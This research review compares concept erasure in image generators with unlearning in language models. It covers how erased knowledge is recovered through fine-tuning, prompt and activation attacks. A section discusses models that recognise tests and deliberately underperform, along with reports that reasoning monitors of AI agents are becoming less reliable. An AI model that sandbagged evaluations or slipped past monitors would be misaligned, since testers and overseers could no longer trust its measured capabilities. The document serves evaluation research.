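Most safety training in both kinds of model uses gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces an error. The training stops when the outputs are good enough, whether or not it has changed all the weights that support the capability. This is a reason to expect suppression in both kinds of model. UCE is an exception because it calculates its new matrices directly. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar direct edits that replace facts in language models. Findings about UCE are more likely to apply to those edits than to refusal training.

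Both kinds of model also use distributed representations, in which many units together represent each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues trace research on such representations in neural networks back to the 1980s. If the concept of a church shares most of its units with the concepts of other buildings, destroying it should damage those concepts too. Gradient ascent did widespread damage in image generators, and it did the same in language models at high learning rates. The tools for studying these representations may not transfer easily between the two kinds of model, since Barez and colleagues list transferability beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

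A third similarity is that an edit reliably affects only inputs like those used in training. Shakibania and colleagues erased the Coca-Cola logo from Liquid, an image generator built on a language model. When they trained the edit on the phrase "Coca-Cola logo", a detector found the logo in 5.2 percent of the test pictures. When they trained it on a description of white handwritten lettering on a red background, which also included the brand name, the detector found the logo in 54.5 percent. In another generator, Emu3-Gen, the figures were 4.1 and 91.2 percent. Language models have the same weakness when a jailbreak gets around refusal.

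These similarities would apply to almost any large neural network, so they are better evidence that suppression is possible in language models than of how much of a capability survives.

### An erasure method carried from pictures to text

Researchers have tested transfer more directly by adapting an erasure method from image generators to language models. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, started from the idea behind ESD, which makes a picture less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), does this for text:

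P_new(X) ∝ P_old(X) · [P_old(X | c₊) / P_old(X | c₋)]^η

X is a passage of text. The prefix c₋ presents the writer as an expert on the unwanted topic, and c₊ as a novice. Suppose the topic is church architecture and the original model gives "nave" and "building" equal probability as the next word. With the expert prefix, "nave" has probability 0.3 and "building" 0.2. With the novice prefix, "nave" has 0.1 and "building" 0.3. At η = 1, the formula multiplies the original probability of "nave" by 1/3 and that of "building" by 1.5, so "building" becomes 4.5 times as likely as "nave". The researchers used η = 500. At that strength, even a word whose novice probability is 0.99 times its expert probability becomes about 150 times less likely before the probabilities are rescaled.

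The researchers trained small add-on weights in the model's early layers to match this target while preserving its predictions on other text. They erased specialised knowledge of biology and computer security, then tested for it with four-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25 percent. In Zephyr-7B, the biology score fell from 64.4 to 29.7 percent and the security score from 44.3 to 27.2. The score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 56.6.

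ELM also did well on harder tests. Linear probes did little better than chance at every layer. An automated search for adversarial prompts failed after 5,000 steps but succeeded on the original model within 200. Retraining on the erased texts raised the biology score to 42.2 percent and the security score to 29.4, so most of the loss remained. Gandikota and colleagues concluded that the knowledge can return but is harder to bring back.

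Che, Casper and colleagues, including Gandikota, later found much more complete recovery in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied ELM and seven other unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried five attacks that change the prompt and six that change the activations or weights. The table shows the biology score in percent for the original model and three of the methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on text to keep, and TAR is designed to withstand retraining. The last column is a score out of 10 for long written answers.

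| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

After unlearning with ELM, the best attack restored the biology score completely. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. They fine-tuned on biology papers, which supply some information, and had no control model that had never been trained on the material. But 16 steps is very little training, and in *Deep Ignorance*, models that had never seen such texts withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The earlier, weaker recovery may reflect a different model or a less effective way of retraining. A failed attempt at recovery sets only a lower limit on what the model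 has kept.

ELM may resist linear probes because it disrupts the model's early layers. Gandikota and colleagues found that when the model read text on the erased topic, activations were unusual in the early layers but normal from the middle layers on. If the early layers no longer process a question properly, the later layers may never retrieve the answer, and a probe would find nothing there even if the weights still held it. This would be the text equivalent of the Eiffel Tower edit, though nobody has shown that this happens.

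Several patterns from image generators recur in language models. ELM, like ESD, suppresses knowledge that further training can restore. Gradient difference makes knowledge hard to recover by prompting and badly damages the model's writing, yet retraining still restores the knowledge, much as it restored erased classes after Sfront. TAR resists retraining best but leaves a model that can barely write.

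The reversal with UCE has no clear counterpart in language models. In image generators, learned vectors easily brought concepts back after UCE, while unrelated training hardly did. Che and colleagues studied 65 unlearned language models and found that prompt attacks usually recovered more from the models where fine-tuning also recovered more. The eight unlearning methods they tested didn't include UCE, so the two results may not conflict.

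### Refusals, encoders and skills

A diffusion model always returns a picture. If someone asks for a church after that concept has been erased, the model may draw a barn, but it can't decline or reply that it doesn't know what a church is. When an image service refuses a request, the refusal normally comes from a filter or a language model around the generator. A language model can itself refuse, change the subject, give a wrong answer or return nothing.

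To keep smaller language models fluent after erasure, Gandikota and colleagues trained them to continue from a sentence that called the topic harmful and suggested a more cheerful one. A model trained this way may have lost its knowledge of the topic, learned to avoid it, or both, so erasure can raise the same problem as refusal training. Image generators have no behaviour comparable to refusal, which makes them of little use for studying it and better suited to studying unlearning.

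Stable Diffusion's developers kept its text encoder frozen while they trained the part that makes pictures, so words enter that part at a few known places, where an edit such as UCE can redirect a name. An ordinary language model has no such boundary, because the same layers process the question and help produce the answer. The finding that many edits only break the link between a name and its picture may therefore depend on Stable Diffusion's design. ELM's effect on early layers suggests that language models can have a similar link, but it is probably harder to isolate.

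Most concepts erased from image generators are things to depict, whereas many worrying capabilities of language models are skills that take several steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the model completes the task in 36 percent of attempts (0.95²⁰). If an edit lowers the success rate at each step to 80 percent, the model completes the task in about 1 percent of attempts. The skill seems to be gone, although the model still does most steps correctly. A little retraining could then appear to restore a whole skill when it has only repaired a small loss at each step.

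Pictures usually degrade more gradually than programs, and a church with badly drawn windows is still recognisable. The number of training steps that indicates the ability to draw churches was suppressed rather than removed could therefore be misleading for programming. A face in an image generator is more like an individual fact in a language model, such as a date of birth.

### Models that recognise tests

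A language model may also detect that it is being tested. This doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but if the model deliberately did worse, a tester could wrongly conclude from its low score that safety training had removed the capability.

One way to notice deliberate failure is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this may become less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before release, reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

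Standard image generators don't reason about why someone sent a prompt, so they can't be used to study whether models withhold capabilities based on such reasoning. This also makes their failures easier to interpret. In language models, the closest controlled case is a password-locked model. Further training on correct answers should depend less on the model's cooperation than prompting does, because it rewards those answers whatever the model would have written. Reinforcement learning offers less protection against withholding because it rewards only the model's own answers.

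The table lists the findings that each difference puts in doubt.

| Difference | Finding that may not carry over | Possible mistake in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators can't refuse | How a model responds after an edit | Taking a refusal for lost knowledge |
| The text encoder is separate | How often an edit only breaks the link to a name | Looking for a single link that isn't there |
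| Targets are depictions | How much retraining indicates suppression | Taking a small loss at each step for removal |
| Image generators don't recognise tests | What a failed prompt shows | Taking deliberate failure for removal |

### Pictures and text, diffusion and next-token prediction

Stable Diffusion generates images by refining the whole output, while Llama generates text one token at a time, so comparing them does not separate the effect of the medium from that of the generation method. Two less common kinds of model make it possible to separate them. Autoregressive image generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, and masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, using the words on both sides of each blank.

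*Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) reports that erasure methods for diffusion models don't work well in autoregressive image generators without changes. Shakibania and colleagues explain why for ESD, which takes the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt for the same noisy picture. In an autoregressive generator, separate runs with and without the prompt soon produce different tokens, so ESD ends up comparing the continuations of two different pictures. When the researchers tried this on Liquid, it ruined the model's pictures before it removed the Coca-Cola logo.

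They solved this by making both predictions from the same partly finished picture. With this and two other changes, the ESD formula worked on next-token scores. In Janus-Pro, another autoregressive generator, the share of pictures with the logo fell from 87.8 to 0.2 percent. *EAR* (2025), an earlier adaptation of ESD, lowered it only to 85.6 percent. The obstacle in this case was the architecture rather than the subject matter. Kumar and colleagues also applied their method, BLOCK, to both kinds of image generator. But Shakibania and colleagues left attacks tailored to the edited model for future work, so their low detection rates don't distinguish removal from suppression.

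*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies diffusion ideas to text. It uses two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and questions about invented authors. The method trains the model to treat these questions as if they were blank, much as an image edit can make "church" equivalent to an empty prompt. One setting, τ, moves the training target between the original model's prediction for a blank question (τ = 1) and an equal probability for every token (τ = 0).

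At τ = 1, LLaDA changed one author's date of birth from June 9 to October 26, 1951. This error resembles an image generator drawing a barn instead of a church, but a reader who doesn't know the right date can't see it. At τ = 0, the model produced gibberish. Lee and colleagues point out that common scores can fail to distinguish between refusals, gibberish and fluent errors.

The gibberish can still contain the forgotten fact. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, used the same method and got a garbled sentence about an author's birth that ended with the correct birthplace, Seoul. They trace part of the problem to how the method measures the distance between the model's prediction and its target. Suppose only two words are possible, the model gives the memorised one a probability q, and the target is one half. The force with which each method lowers the memorised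 word's score is

Lee and colleagues: q(1 − q) · log[q / (1 − q)]
Garber and Tirer: q − 1/2

At q = 0.999, the first is about 0.007 and the second 0.499. The original method therefore has almost no effect on the words that the model has memorised best, while the revised one affects them strongly. After unlearning with the revised method, models usually returned an empty answer. Garber and Tirer consider this safer than a wrong answer, but a tester learns less from it about what the model retains.

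ESD doesn't stall in this way because its loss is the squared difference between noise predictions, so the gradient is larger when the predictions are further apart. The problem comes from predicting probabilities for tokens, which autoregressive image generators also do. So it matters whether a model outputs tokens or continuous values, as well as whether it generates images or text and whether it uses diffusion or next-token prediction.

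Architecture can also change the results among image generators. For one category of unsafe images, Tae and colleagues used the same relearning objective on Stable Diffusion and Flux after each of six erasure methods. Average detection of these images rose from 8.6 to 40.3 percent in Stable Diffusion and from 7.6 to 50.5 percent in Flux. But recovery after MACE was the lowest of the six methods in Stable Diffusion (20.0 percent) and the highest in Flux (58.3 percent). Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the two models' results was −0.6.

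Six methods are too few to show that the order reverses, and five of the six Flux results lie within seven points of each other. The researchers also had to adapt some methods to Flux. Still, nothing here suggests that the order is stable from one image generator to another, so it would be risky to assume that it carries over to language models.

### A matched experiment

A better test of transfer would use the same knowledge, edits and recovery tests in all four kinds of model. Researchers could invent 40 animals and give each a name and eight features, such as horn shape and tail pattern, with four possible values per feature. They would show these features in pictures and state them in short texts. Because the combinations are arbitrary, a model that had never learned an animal could only guess its features and would get 25 percent right in either medium.

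The researchers would then train four small models of similar size from scratch:

| | Refines the whole output | Adds one token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| **Pictures** | Image diffusion model | Autoregressive image generator |
| **Text** | Masked diffusion language model | Ordinary language model |

Each model would learn all 40 animals during pretraining, along with much other material. A matching control would learn only 20 of them. With five random starting points for each, this makes 40 training runs. The researchers would then erase the other 20 animals from the full models with five edits:

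- a redirected name, as in UCE
- a target that subtracts the concept, as in ESD, ELM and *Obliviate*
- gradient ascent
- a method hardened against prompt searches
- a password lock, as a known case of suppression

Researchers would adjust the strength of each edit until ordinary prompts gave the same score as the control, while scores for the remaining animals fell by no more than five percentage points. If an edit couldn't meet both conditions in one of the models, that would itself be a difference between the systems.

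The recovery tests would be the same in every case. Testers would search for a learned vector that could replace the animal's name, and supply four of an animal's features to see whether the model fills in the other four. They would also retrain the model on unrelated material, and on ten of the erased animals before asking about the other ten. They would then retrain it on all the erased animals and use the ratio e/n to compare how quickly it learns them with how quickly the control does.

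| Result | Meaning for transfer |
|---|---|
| The edits come out in the same order in all four models, with similar ratios | Strong support, including for conclusions about numbers of steps |
| The order is the same but the ratios differ | Image generators can help compare methods but can't set thresholds |
| The order differs between pictures and text, whatever the architecture | Strong evidence against transfer |
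| The order depends on the architecture but not on pictures or text | Autoregressive image generators are the better model organism |
| The order changes with the random starting point | The tests are too noisy to decide |

Five edits can be ordered in 120 ways, so two models would produce the same order by chance once in 120 times. The tests should show clear suppression from the password lock in every model. If they didn't, the tests would be faulty.

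Small models might still behave differently from large ones. Training a large control is expensive, but *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible substitute, a language model that keeps knowledge of a subject in a component that researchers can switch off. With the Harry Potter component off, the model relearned the books at almost the same rate as one retrained without them, and it resisted adversarial prompts about as well. Researchers could use such a model to check that their tests can detect removal.

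The matched experiment wouldn't cover refusal, long tasks or test recognition, which researchers have to study in language models. But generators such as Liquid and Janus-Pro allow one further comparison, because the same network handles both pictures and text. After Shakibania and colleagues erased up to five kinds of object from Janus-Pro, its score on questions about objects in pictures was about 87.5, compared with 87.8 before. Those questions concerned objects in general, so the score doesn't show whether a model that no longer draws a tench can still recognise one. A tester could ask the model to identify a tench in a photograph and describe one in words, then retrain it only on written descriptions and see whether it draws the fish again.
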